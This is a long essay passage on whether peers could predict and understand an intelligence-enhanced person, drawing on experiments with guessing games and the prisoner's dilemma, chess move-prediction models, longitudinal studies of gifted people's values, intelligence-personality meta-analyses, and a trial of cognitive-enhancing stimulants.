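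In what economists call level-k reasoning, k is the number of steps of "what will they think I think" that a player takes. A level-0 player ignores the other players' reasoning, and a player at any higher level makes the best reply to players one level below.

A player can follow the chain of reasoning to its end and still lose. Suppose the other two choose 20 and 60. If she chooses 0, the average is 26.7 and the target is 18.7, so the player who chose 20 wins. If she chooses 25, the average is 35, the target is 24.5, and she wins. She needs to know how far the others will follow the chain, and she can't work that out from the rules of the game alone.

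In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) had 780 students at the University of Arizona play this game ten times in fixed groups of three, for $6 a round. The students first took a 60-question Raven test, in which they completed visual patterns. Some then played with two others from their own half of the scores, and the rest played in mixed groups. Everyone knew which half each member of their group came from.

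In the first round, the two halves played almost identically, choosing 42.9 and 43.6 on average, but they diverged in later rounds. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 29 percent of cases in the more able groups, 15 percent in the mixed groups and 13 percent in the less able groups. A prediction based only on the theory of the game would therefore have been most accurate for the more able groups, but even there it would have been wrong most of the time.

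To find out how the players reasoned, Gill and Prowse fitted a level-k model to their choices. In the model, a level-k player chooses 0.7^k times the group's average from the previous round, with some random error, and some players move up a level during the game. The table shows the players' average level and how much less they earned over nine rounds than the model's best-performing type would have earned in their place.

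| Players | Average level | Earnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Abler half, among themselves | 1.97 | $4.59 |
| Abler half, in mixed groups | 1.76 | $4.61 |
| Less able half, in mixed groups | 1.52 | $7.75 |
| Less able half, among themselves | 1.63 | $5.75 |

The abler students reasoned about a fifth of a step further when more of their opponents were able. The less able students did not adjust, which cost them about $2 each. They reasoned slightly less far against abler opponents, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

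In the mixed groups, the abler students earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds, even though the two halves chose nearly the same numbers on average. Their lead was 11 cents in the first round, too little to distinguish from luck, and grew to 79 cents by the last. In Gill and Prowse's model, the lead grew through learning, with about 60 percent of the abler students in these groups moving up a level as they played, compared with 28 percent of the others. Gill and Prowse suggest that the less able students may have lost heart when they saw themselves losing, in which case part of the gap came from a difference in effort. Either way, peers who judged an enhanced person by their first few dealings with her would probably underestimate how far ahead she would get once she had seen how they behaved.

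Gill and Prowse also gave personality questionnaires to 270 of the students and found that those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable did better. A one standard deviation increase in this combination of traits raised earnings by 13 cents a round, compared with 11 cents for the same increase in scores on the Raven puzzle test. They cite research linking agreeableness with skill at working out what others are thinking. A treatment that raised only a person's test scores might therefore improve her ability to anticipate her peers less than those peers would fear.

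### Knowing that an opponent is cleverer

The less able students knew when they were facing abler opponents but did not change how they played. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) offers a theory of why this can happen. It distinguishes how far a person can think from how far she chooses to think against a particular opponent.

In their model, a player takes another step of reasoning as long as its value to her is at least as great as the mental effort it costs. Call the last step she takes K, her limit. She then decides what to do in two stages:

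- The number of steps she expects from her opponent is her estimate of his limit or K − 1, whichever is smaller.
- The number of steps she acts on is one more than that.

The term is K − 1 rather than K because she cannot imagine an opponent who reasons as far as she does. If she could, she would see the best reply to him and would already have reasoned one step further.

Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a simpler game. Two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens, and if they name the same number, both get 10 extra. Someone who ignores her opponent names 20, and each step of reasoning lowers the number by one.

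Suppose Marta's limit is five steps and Luis's is two, and both know that she is the better thinker. Luis can imagine her taking only one step and naming 19, so he names 18. Marta foresees this, names 17 and collects the bonus. Luis's failure to predict her is a small-scale case of Vinge's Principle, and telling him that she is even more brilliant than he thought would not help, because he is already thinking as far as he can. Marta, however, gains a lot from knowing Luis's limit. If she believed he would take four steps, she would name 15 and miss the bonus.

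Alaoui and Penta ran the experiment with 120 students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. They divided half of them by subject, into mathematics and sciences or humanities, and the other half by their score on a test of logic puzzles, into "high" and "low". They expected students to regard the science and high-scoring groups as the better strategists. Each student played against someone with the same label and against someone with the other label. In a third version, for example, a science student played against a number that a humanities student had chosen when facing another humanities student, so the opponent could not have been trying to outguess a science student.

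The science and high-scoring students named 17.3 on average against their own group, 17.7 against the other group, and 18.0 in the third version. As the model predicts, they took fewer steps against people they thought would take fewer. But the shift was less than one step, and the difference between 17.3 and 17.7 was only weakly significant. The humanities and low-scoring students named 16.9, 16.8 and 16.9, so they made no measurable adjustment.

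The first group also seem to have misjudged the second. They named higher numbers because they expected the humanities and low-scoring students to do so, but those students named slightly lower numbers than they did. The mistake probably cost them little, since the most profitable choices in the experiment were usually 17 and 18. Still, it suggests that the cleverer party may misread the other. These students relied on a stereotype about who thinks strategically, and an enhanced person with a low opinion of her peers could make the same error.

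When Alaoui and Penta raised the bonus from 20 tokens to 80, or from €1 to €4, both groups named lower numbers. The humanities and low-scoring students moved the most, from about 16.9 to 15.6, which is more than one step, so they had apparently not been at the limit of their ability before. Part of the change may not reflect deeper thought, because a larger bonus makes it worth giving up a token for even a slightly better chance of winning it. If it does, peers who failed to anticipate an enhanced person in small matters might do better when a lot depended on it. With the larger bonus, the science and high-scoring students also stopped treating the two kinds of opponent differently, as if they expected both kinds to think hard for that amount.

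Naming a lower number does not always indicate higher intelligence. *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game* (2024) compared finance professionals with students in a version of this game. The professionals named lower numbers, although the two groups scored similarly on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Students who scored higher on that test tended to name higher numbers. Professional experience of outguessing other people may matter more in this game than general ability.

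### When the textbook answer fails

Experiments with chess masters show that you can badly mispredict someone much cleverer than yourself if you work out, or look up, what a perfect reasoner would do and assume that she will do it. In the centipede game, two players take turns either stopping the game and taking the larger share of a pot of money, or passing and letting the pot grow. A player who reasons backward from the last turn finds that she should stop at once, because on each turn a player does better by stopping than by letting the other stop on the next.

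Gill and Prowse describe two experiments in which competitive chess players, who habitually reason backward, played this game once. In the first, by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 69 percent of first movers stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. In the second, Levitt, List and Sadoff used the same game with similar players and stakes, but only 4 percent of first movers stopped immediately, and none of the grandmasters did.

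Every grandmaster in both experiments was surely capable of the reasoning. Whether a player should act on it depends on what they expect the other player to do, because both earn more if they both pass for a while. An observer who knew how able the players were and that they wanted money could still have confidently predicted the wrong result in either experiment.

Ordinary players can be easy to predict even where theory says they should not be. Alaoui and Penta re-examine a game from a 2001 study by the economists Goeree and Holt. The first player chooses between Top, which pays either 320 or 40, and Bottom, which pays either 40 or 80. The second player has to guess this choice, because her best reply depends on it. In equilibrium, the first player should choose each option half the time. More than 95 percent of first players chose Top, hoping for the 320, and about 80 percent of second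 players anticipated this and replied correctly. They predicted well because the temptation was obvious and they would have felt it themselves. Peers could predict an enhanced person in the same way, by considering what would tempt them, as long as the same things tempted her.

### Predicting chess moves from a player's rating

The guessing games have simple rules and last a few minutes. Chess is much harder, and websites hold records of vast numbers of games between players of measured skill. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these records to build Maia, a program designed to play the move a person would play instead of the best one.

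Maia is a neural network trained on games from the chess website Lichess. It estimates which move players of a given rating usually choose in a position, without searching ahead through possible continuations as most chess programs do. The original version consists of nine models, for ratings from 1100 to 1900 in steps of 100. Researchers judge such programs by move-matching accuracy, which is how often the program's top prediction is the move the person made.

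McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the chess program Maia matched human moves much more often than ordinary chess programs did, even though the strongest of those can beat any human. Being better than people at a task is therefore a different skill from predicting what they will do. An enhanced person who outperformed her peers would still have to study them to predict their behavior, which bears on the common fear that a sufficiently intelligent person could predict everyone around her.

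The chess model Maia is less encouraging for peers trying to predict an enhanced person. Each of its settings fits players best at one level of skill, so a model of weaker play is less accurate on much stronger players. Training a model to predict strong players, such as those rated 1900, doesn't require understanding why they play as they do, but it does require records of games by many such players. Nobody could train a model like this for the first extremely enhanced person, since there would be no records of anyone at her level.

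Newer programs try to describe how play changes with skill. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate models with a single one that covers all ratings, and tests it on games between players of equal and unequal strength. Besides accuracy, it measures whether the predictions are consistent from one rating to the next. They would be inconsistent if, for example, players were predicted to find a good move at 1300, miss it at 1400 and find it again at 1500. If play changed smoothly with skill, someone could reasonably guess how people play at 2000 from how they play at 1500, 1700 and 1900. Such guesses would get worse further from the data, and an extreme enhancement would lie far beyond it.

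*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents the program Allie, which also predicts how long a player will think and when she will resign. Allie uses all the earlier moves in a game, whereas the original Maia does not use all of them. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) explicitly models the thinking behind a move. Its title claims a 25 percent improvement, and the baseline is Maia.

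Predicting who will win becomes easier as the gap widens. Under the standard Elo formula for chess ratings, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in rating. The share is 50 percent between equals, about 91 percent with a gap of 400 points, and 99 percent with a gap of 800, which is the distance between the lowest and highest of the original Maia models. A spectator with no knowledge of chess could make this forecast from two numbers. As with Deep Blue, the forecast depends on knowing that both players want to win.

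### Cooperation in groups sorted by intelligence

In chess, one player can gain only what the other loses, but in the prisoner's dilemma both players can do well if they cooperate. When the same two people play the dilemma repeatedly, each has to predict whether the other will keep cooperating.

For his 2008 paper *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Garett Jones compared student populations in prisoner's dilemma experiments from 1959 to 2003. Such comparisons are limited because universities differ in more than their students' intelligence. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) avoided this problem by sorting people into groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. They found that intelligence had a large positive effect on cooperation in the long run, and that only the more intelligent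 groups came to cooperate almost all the time.

The same researchers repeated the experiment in another country and added mixed groups. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) tested 214 students at the University of Heidelberg and brought them back two days later to play. About half of the students played in sessions sorted by test score, and the rest played in mixed sessions. IQs ranged from 76 to 106 in the lower sessions and from 102 to 127 in the higher ones. The experimenters did not explain how they had formed the groups, and when they asked afterward, only one student mentioned intelligence.

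In each round, both players scored 48 if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 50 and the other player 12. After every round, the same pair had a 75 percent chance of playing again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. When a match ended, everyone got a new partner.

Suppose a student chooses between defecting every time and playing tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Her expected score in a match is:

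- Tit for tat against tit for tat: 4 × 48 = 192.
- Always defecting against tit for tat: 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.
- Tit for tat against always defecting: 12 + 3 × 25 = 87.
- Always defecting against always defecting: 4 × 25 = 100.

A player would gain 67 by cooperating with a cooperative partner and lose 13 by trying to cooperate with a defector. Tit for tat is therefore the better choice if she expects more than 13 / (67 + 13), or about 16 percent, of her partners to play it too. With these payoffs, students who wanted money and understood the game had good reason to cooperate unless they expected almost everybody else to defect.

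Intelligence made no significant difference to whether a student cooperated in the very first round. The groups then diverged, as in the guessing game. The higher-intelligence sessions soon reached almost complete cooperation, while the lower-intelligence sessions improved more slowly and did not reach that level. Students who had met cooperative partners were more likely to open the next match by cooperating, so early cooperation tended to spread through a session.

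More intelligent people cooperated more in this experiment because cooperating earned them more. Proto and colleagues did not find that they were kinder, and did not design the experiment to show it. If betrayal had earned more, the same skill at learning the game could have made them better at betraying one another.

### What happened in the mixed groups

Mixing the students helped the less able ones more than it hurt the others. In the first 20 matches, students in the lower sessions cooperated about 22 percent less often than those in the mixed sessions, and students in the higher sessions about 10 percent more often. After that, the higher and mixed sessions no longer differed significantly, but students in the lower sessions still cooperated less. Payoffs followed the same pattern, and the average payoff was higher with mixing. Proto and colleagues conclude that the less able students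 learned to cooperate from the more able ones.

The more able students in mixed-ability groups were less likely to cooperate in the round after a partner defected while they were cooperating than more able students who played only among themselves. The less able students reacted to such a defection in much the same way in both settings.

Proto and colleagues attribute the harshness to errors. Following a strategy takes attention and memory, and a player may forget what the partner did last time or choose the wrong action. They estimate average error rates between 2 and 10 percent, with higher rates in early matches and among less intelligent players. Two players might both cooperate until they see a defection and then defect for the rest of the match. If each makes an error with probability e in every round, their chance of getting through four rounds without one is (1 − e)^8, which is about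 85 percent when e is 2 percent but only 43 percent when e is 10 percent. As errors become more common, patient strategies earn less, and Proto and colleagues show in a mathematical model that players who learn from experience will move toward harsher ones.

Players forgive more readily when they know that their partner did not cause an error. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment by Fudenberg and others in which participants knew that the experimenter sometimes changed a player's choice at random, and they became more lenient. They may have reasoned that punishing a partner for an error he had not caused would not make him more careful.

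An enhanced person's friends have reason to be cautious before deciding that her values have changed. Suppose she was patient before the treatment but now quickly breaks off dealings with anyone who lets her down. She may care less about people than she used to. But the abler students in Heidelberg became less forgiving because of the company they were in, though nobody had altered what they wanted. She might similarly mistake ordinary forgetfulness for carelessness or bad faith, because she would rarely forget things herself. Her friends could check by watching how she treats people who seldom make mistakes, or by explaining why someone made a particular mistake and seeing how she responds.

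### When players know each other's scores

The Heidelberg students did not know how intelligent their partners were, but an enhanced person's peers would often know about her enhancement. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied what happens when players have this information. Disclosure reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less able.

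They also tested the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to do something together but disagree about what to do. For example, a couple might want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. When one outcome was only slightly better for one player than for the other, disclosure made it harder for the pair to agree, because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

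If the abler players reasoned that a less able partner would give way, they predicted wrongly, because the partner often held out and both lost. In Alaoui and Penta's terms, the abler player expected to be one step ahead, but the best reply to someone who will not give way is to go along with them, even for an abler player.

These were short games between anonymous students who could not talk. Peers who live alongside an enhanced person would have more ways to build trust than the students had, because they could discuss a disagreement with her, ask others how she had treated them, and refuse to deal with her again. But the abler players began to distrust their partners and push for their own way over a difference of perhaps 20 IQ points, with only a few euros at stake.

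## What studies of highly intelligent people show about their values

Every student in the Heidelberg games had reason to want euros, because the experimenters paid in euros. To learn what very able people care about when nobody sets the payoffs, psychologists have to follow their lives, and a few have done so for decades. One of the fullest records comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began in 1971.

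Ordinary school tests cannot distinguish a bright thirteen-year-old from an exceptional one, because both get nearly everything right. Stanley's team therefore gave children of 12 and 13 the SAT, the American college entrance exam, meant for students about to leave school. The first participants, from 1972 to 1974, were in the top 1 percent of their age group. A later group, from the early 1980s, was in the top 1 in 10,000 and scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part. Those ranks begin at IQs of about 135 and 156, roughly where a strong enhancement would put an average person. The participants are reasonable stand-ins for people who receive such an enhancement before birth, but less so for adults enhanced later.

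### Values at 13 and at 33

Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996), in *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, gave 203 participants from the top 1 percent in intellectual ability the same questionnaire at age 13 and at age 33. It covers six kinds of concern: theoretical (finding the truth), economic, political (power and influence), aesthetic, social (helping people) and religious. People have to choose between them, so a higher score on one means a lower score elsewhere. The scores show only how a person ranks the six concerns, so someone who cares passionately about all of them gets the same profile as someone who is lukewarm about them all.

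Across the six values, the correlation between participants' scores at 13 and at 33 averaged 0.37. At that correlation, if scores follow the bell curve, a girl who is more religious than the average participant at 13 has about a 62 percent chance of still being so at 33, compared with 50 percent if the two scores were unrelated.

The researchers also compared each person's full ranking of values at 13 and 33. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.39 and the mean was 0.30, which suggests that most people kept a recognisable version of their old ranking while a minority changed a great deal. A participant's top value at 13 was also their top value at 33, or closely related to it, more often than chance would predict. The theoretical, economic and political values were closely related among men, as were the aesthetic, social and religious values among women.

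These correlations are weak for forecasting a person's values, but they probably understate how stable the values were, because people don't give identical answers even when they retake a questionnaire after a week. If each sitting had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.46 would show up as 0.37. Thirteen is also an early age to measure values, since few people of any ability have settled priorities by then. Without a matching group of ordinary children, these figures can't show whether gifted people's values are more or less changeable than other people's.

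Interests were somewhat more stable than values, though they were measured over 15 years rather than 20. Lubinski, Benbow and Ryan (1995) tested the vocational interests of 162 gifted people at age 13 and again at 28. The median correlation between the two tests was 0.46 for how people ranked within the group on each interest, and 0.57 for how each person's own interests ranked against one another.

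These people's priorities changed greatly over twenty years, although none of them had received an enhancement. If an enhanced child's values had changed just as much by age 33, her parents would therefore have no good reason to blame the enhancement, unless similar children without it had changed less.

### From test scores to careers

Values can also help predict what people do. Achter, Lubinski and colleagues (1999) tried to predict from the SAT scores and values of 432 gifted thirteen-year-olds whether the degree each finished ten years later would be in the humanities, in mathematics and science, or in something else. Using values as well as SAT scores gave better predictions than using SAT scores alone. Two children with the same mathematics scores might choose different fields because one cared more about people than about theories.

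Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, extended this to age 50. They followed 677 people and counted as eminent those who had become, for example, full professors at research universities, Fortune 500 executives, distinguished judges or award-winning writers. They made their predictions from a weighted sum of each child's test scores and values, keeping the weights that had worked for college degrees rather than fitting new ones to the careers. The formula still distinguished people who became eminent in mathematics and science from those who became eminent in verbal and humanistic fields. They repeated the analysis on 605 students from top science and engineering doctoral programmes, first tested around age 25, and got the same result.

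The formula predicted the field in which someone might excel much better than it predicted whether she would excel. According to *Annals of Psychometry* (2019), a blog post on the paper, about 10 percent of the 677 became eminent, as did about 20 percent of the doctoral students. The post's guess for the general population is one in a thousand, which would make the gifted children perhaps a hundred times as likely as others to become eminent, though about nine out of ten of them did not. In a release from the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, Benbow claims only that abilities and preferences at 13 indicate the types of field in which a gifted child might ultimately contribute.

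A person's choice of field also doesn't directly show what they value for its own sake. A researcher could correctly predict that a girl will become a leading surgeon without ever learning why she wanted to be one.

### What they wanted at fifty

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, followed up with 1,650 participants four decades after the first tests, and about 72 percent replied. Their careers were exceptional. Together they held 681 patents, and 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university.

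Their answers about what mattered were less exceptional. The team asked them an open question about what made their lives worth living, and sorted the replies by whether they mentioned family or work. In 2017 and 2018, it asked the group from the top 1 in 10,000 the same question, when they were about fifty.

| Ability at 13 | Men naming family | Women naming family | Men naming work | Women naming work |
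|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 60% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 60% | 66% | 20% | 18% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 68% | 75% | 18% | 25% |

Family matters no less toward the bottom of the table, which suggests that great intelligence does not draw people away from ordinary attachments. The groups grew up in slightly different decades, which could affect the comparison. People may also say "family" because it is the respectable answer, but that temptation applies to all three groups.

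Ordinary facts about a person, such as their sex, also still helped predict their values. Men on average put more weight on income, full-time work and making an impact, and women on community, close relationships and part-time work, much as in the general population. In the two older groups, 30 percent of the women and 7 percent of the men said they would work less than 40 hours a week in their ideal job. In the 1-in-10,000 group the figures were about 25 percent and under 10 percent. Someone who knew a good deal about Americans born in the 1960s could have guessed the direction of all these differences without knowing anything about highly intelligent people.

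Lubinski and colleagues found that men and women did not differ in how much they wanted to improve the human condition. Everyone who finished the survey could keep a $20 gift card or give the money to a scholarship fund for poorer gifted students, and about two thirds donated it. This was the survey's only test of generosity with real money, but it is a weak one because $20 meant little to people with median incomes of around $140,000 for men and $80,000 for women, and no comparison group got the same offer.

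### Intelligence and character

The participants' answers cover only the top of the intelligence range. To see how personality varies across the whole range, psychologists correlate scores on intelligence tests with scores on personality questionnaires. Most use the "Big Five" traits: openness (curiosity and a liking for ideas and art), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood).

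*Personality and intelligence* (Anglim and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that pooled earlier results on 162,636 people, found that among the Big Five personality traits, intelligence correlated most strongly with openness (0.20) and neuroticism (−0.09). Its correlation with agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, was weaker than either. *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) compared 79 personality traits with 97 cognitive abilities and found that some narrower parts of neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness are also related to particular abilities.

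The psychologist Stewart-Williams takes the two papers as a challenge to the old view that intelligence and personality are largely independent. The papers rule out complete independence, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in openness (0.2² = 0.04).

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) or psychopathy, except that more intelligent people scored slightly lower on the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy. This is only partly reassuring. If 1 percent of ordinary people are dangerously callous and enhancement does not change that, 1 percent of enhanced people will be too, and they will be better at getting what they want.

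In *Ordinary extraordinary* (2020), Likhanov, Tsigeman and colleagues gave personality and behaviour questionnaires to 973 adolescents selected for high performance in science and mathematics and to 1,261 unselected adolescents of about the same age. They called the differences between the two groups "elusive".

### The group shifts and its members still differ

Small correlations might add up to something large if the gain in intelligence were large enough. Suppose a treatment brings a group of people to four standard deviations above the mean, at IQ 160. For an average person this is a gain of 60 points, a little more than a strong enhancement. If a trait has a correlation of r = 0.2 with intelligence, then at z = 4 standard deviations:

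- The group's average on the trait is r·z = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 standard deviations above the ordinary average.
- The spread within the group is √(1 − r²) = √0.96 ≈ 0.98, or 98 percent of the normal spread.

If the trait is openness, the average member of this group is more open than about 79 percent of ordinary people. But members differ from one another almost as much as ordinary people do, and about one in five is less open than the average ordinary person, so peers who treated them all as restless intellectuals would often be wrong. For gains of 30 to 50 IQ points from an average start, the shift would be 0.4 to 0.67 standard deviations. A trait uncorrelated with intelligence would not shift.

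The change is more visible at the extremes. About 2.3 percent of ordinary people are more than two standard deviations above the mean in openness. About 11 percent of enhanced people would be above that same level, so somebody who met a few hundred of them might overestimate how different they were as a group.

This calculation assumes that the relation is linear at every level of IQ. Only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or more, so a representative sample of 162,636 people would contain about five of them. The line is therefore fitted almost entirely to people with much lower IQs. The relation could flatten or reverse above IQ 150 without anyone having noticed, and there are no data on extreme enhancement.

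The estimated shift of 0.8 also assumes that raising intelligence by treatment has the same effect as being born with more of it. Whether it does depends on why intelligence and openness go together. If intelligent people become curious because ideas come easily to them, the treatment should make people more open. It should not if curious people do better on tests because they read more, since the treatment raises intelligence without the reading. Anglim and colleagues found that openness is more closely related to acquired knowledge than to reasoning with unfamiliar material, which suggests that at least part of the link exists because curiosity raises test scores. If so, the estimate of 0.8 is too high.

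### Siblings and political beliefs

Comparing siblings is a way to separate causation from correlation. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so if one sister inherits more of the variants associated with intelligence than the other, the difference is due to chance and not to their parents' wealth or how many books they owned.

In a 2024 paper, *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis, Willoughby and Lee studied IQ and polygenic scores in more than 300 American families with biological or adopted children. Across the whole sample, both IQ and the polygenic scores predicted all six of their political scales. Within families, the sibling with the higher IQ or polygenic score tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. The IQ result held even after the researchers allowed for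 differences in income and education. They consider this perhaps the strongest evidence so far that intelligence directly affects political beliefs.

The study's design is closer to embryo selection than any other in this literature, because a company selecting embryos uses the same kind of score to choose between potential siblings. If the result holds up, parents who select for intelligence also slightly influence their child's politics.

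It is less clear whether these genes affect people's final values. A woman may come to oppose long prison sentences because she has read that they do not reduce crime, while her final values stay the same. Genetic scores for educational attainment also pick up variants that affect persistence and temperament, so some of the effect may not come from intelligence. The families lived in one country, at a time when its universities leaned liberal. Intelligent people are good at absorbing the views of the educated people around them, and in another century the same genes might have made them more likely to support the established church.

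### Children with nobody to play with

People may not understand someone even when they find that person's values familiar. Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York, spent 23 years looking for children in and around the city with an IQ of 180 or more, and found twelve. Her account of them, *Children Above 180 IQ*, came out in 1942, after her death.

She calculated each score by dividing the child's mental age (the age at which an average child performs equally well) by the child's real age, then multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who reasons like an average eleven-year-old gets 11 / 6 × 100 ≈ 183. Modern scores are based on how a person ranks among people of the same age, and only about one person in 20 million is above 180, so most of the twelve would probably score lower today.

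Most of the highly intelligent children Hollingworth studied played little with others, though she did not think they were unsociable by nature. Many had tried to make friends and failed because they used words the others did not know and wanted to organise every game into something complicated. Years before their classmates, they also began to ask where the world came from and what happens after death, and they had no one their own age to ask. She thought children with IQs between about 125 and 155 had it easiest, since they were clever enough to do well and similar enough to other children to be understood.

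One sympathetic observer's account of twelve children is not enough to establish a rule, and results from the 1-in-10,000 group suggest that such isolation need not last. At fifty, about four in five of the men and three in four of the women were married, and the group scored in the top quarter on several measures of well-being. But they had been able to go to universities and jobs where many people were nearly as able as they were. The first extremely enhanced person would not find such peers at any university.

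Hollingworth also thought a child could lead others only if the child was more intelligent than they were, but not too much more. She estimated that the child could no longer lead once the gap passed about 30 IQ points, which is also the smallest gain that counts as a strong enhancement.

### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

Antonakis, House and Simonton tested a similar idea on adults in their 2017 paper, *Can super smart leaders suffer from too much of a good thing?* Simonton had argued in 1985 that a leader's influence rises with intelligence at first because she solves more of the group's problems, then falls because fewer people can follow what she says. In his model, influence peaked when the leader's intelligence was about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average.

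The three researchers gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in international companies and asked colleagues to rate the managers' leadership. After adjusting for personality, age, sex, company and country, they found that ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, close to the peak Simonton's model had predicted, and then fell.

The managers' colleagues rated how good their leadership looked, not how well their decisions turned out. A manager with an IQ of 140 may have made excellent plans and explained them badly. Few managers score that high, so the falling part of the curve is based on fewer people than the rising part. Still, an enhanced person whose IQ was 30 to 50 points above her colleagues' would be well past the peak. They would probably think less of her than of someone only slightly cleverer than themselves, whatever her values were. They might also mistake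 their confusion about her plans for a sign that she was cold or scheming, and so misjudge what she wanted.

### Does judgement improve with IQ?

*HIA and X-risk part 2*, a forum post by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, lists every reason he could think of why amplifying human intelligence might make a catastrophe from advanced AI more likely, including reasons he does not believe. One is that treatments will raise IQ, which tests can measure, but not wisdom. He compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult, which would be a disaster unless she also had an adult's self-control.

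In the discussion below the post, a commenter offered evidence for this worry. He said that if his IQ was 145, about 11 million people on Earth were smarter than he was, and almost none of them were trying to reduce the risk from AI. He named the mathematician Terence Tao as one who wasn't. He argued that the more likely explanation now is that strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, rises little with intelligence, though ten years ago one could have said that these people had never thought about the risk. He also cited how long it took for anyone to write down some very obvious strategic arguments.

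The figure of 11 million assumed a mean IQ of 100 for the whole world. Another commenter pointed out that test makers set that mean in rich, healthy countries. With a world mean of 90, the number falls to about 1 million. The first commenter later used chatbots to help make estimates country by country, which gave totals of roughly 6 to 7.5 million. These lower figures don't undermine the argument, which depends only on there being very many such people.

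The commenter's argument has a more serious gap, because almost no one at any level of intelligence works on the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of the 6 million people above IQ 145 work on it, and that 600 of the other 8 billion do. The first rate is one in 10,000 and the second is about one in 13 million. People above IQ 145 would then be more than a thousand times as likely to work on the problem, even though nearly all of them would still be doing something else. To show that intelligence makes little difference, the commenter would have to compare the two rates.

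The commenter also treats a difference in aims as a failure of judgement. A mathematician who ignores the risk may have looked into it and concluded that it is exaggerated. That would be a disagreement about judgement, though the commenter may be the one who is wrong. Or she may agree that the risk is serious but prefer to prove theorems and bring up her children. This is plausible, since most of the gifted people in the midlife surveys named their families when asked what made life worth living.

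The objection could still be right. One participant said his view depended on this question more than any other. Another guessed that amplification would be valuable anyway, but said people should also look for ways to improve other traits, starting with good parenting. A third wanted a "WQ" test for wisdom, but acknowledged that nobody has one.

If strategic judgement lags behind, peers should not assume that an enhanced person will succeed at whatever she tries. They might be 95 percent sure that a brilliant chemist will synthesise the compound she wants, but have no reason to be as confident that she will win a seat in parliament. Her political mistakes would be easier to foresee than her chemistry, because her peers make the same sort of mistakes themselves.

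## What drugs and brain stimulation have done to people's values

Doctors and experimenters have deliberately changed many adults' brains with drugs and electrodes, usually to treat an illness, and some of them recorded what people wanted afterwards. The long surveys of gifted people cannot provide this evidence, because the people who answered at fifty had been clever since childhood.

### Drugs taken to improve thinking

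Healthy students and office workers take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three of these drugs on a problem that is hard in the same way as planning a delivery round. Volunteers saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pick the most valuable set that a knapsack could hold. Taking the items with the most value for their weight is quick but often misses the best set. People can find that set reliably only by searching systematically.

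Forty people aged 18 to 35 made four visits, at least a week apart. At each visit they took a capsule of 30 mg of methylphenidate (Ritalin), 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, so that each person took all four in random order. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which one they had taken. Ninety minutes after each capsule, they tried eight problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

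The drugs made people work harder but less well. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They also moved about six more items in or out of the knapsack per attempt, and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil had no clear effect on effort. People on the drugs still found the best set about half the time, but the sets they submitted were worth slightly less. On all three drugs, each move added less value than it did with the placebo, as if the problems were 1.5 points harder on a scale where they ranged from 0 to 4.

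People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. According to Bowman and colleagues, people on the drugs were more random the first time they filled the knapsack, which spoiled a good method, while people without much of a method gained from trying for longer. A reversal this striking needs to be replicated in more than forty people. If it holds, a skilled person's choices would be harder to guess on these drugs even though she would be no cleverer, just as the randomly playing chess program's moves were hard to guess.

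A meta-analysis described in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* found that, on simpler laboratory tasks, methylphenidate helped somewhat with memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function (planning and self-control). Studies of these drugs therefore cannot show how a real gain in intelligence affects a person's values.

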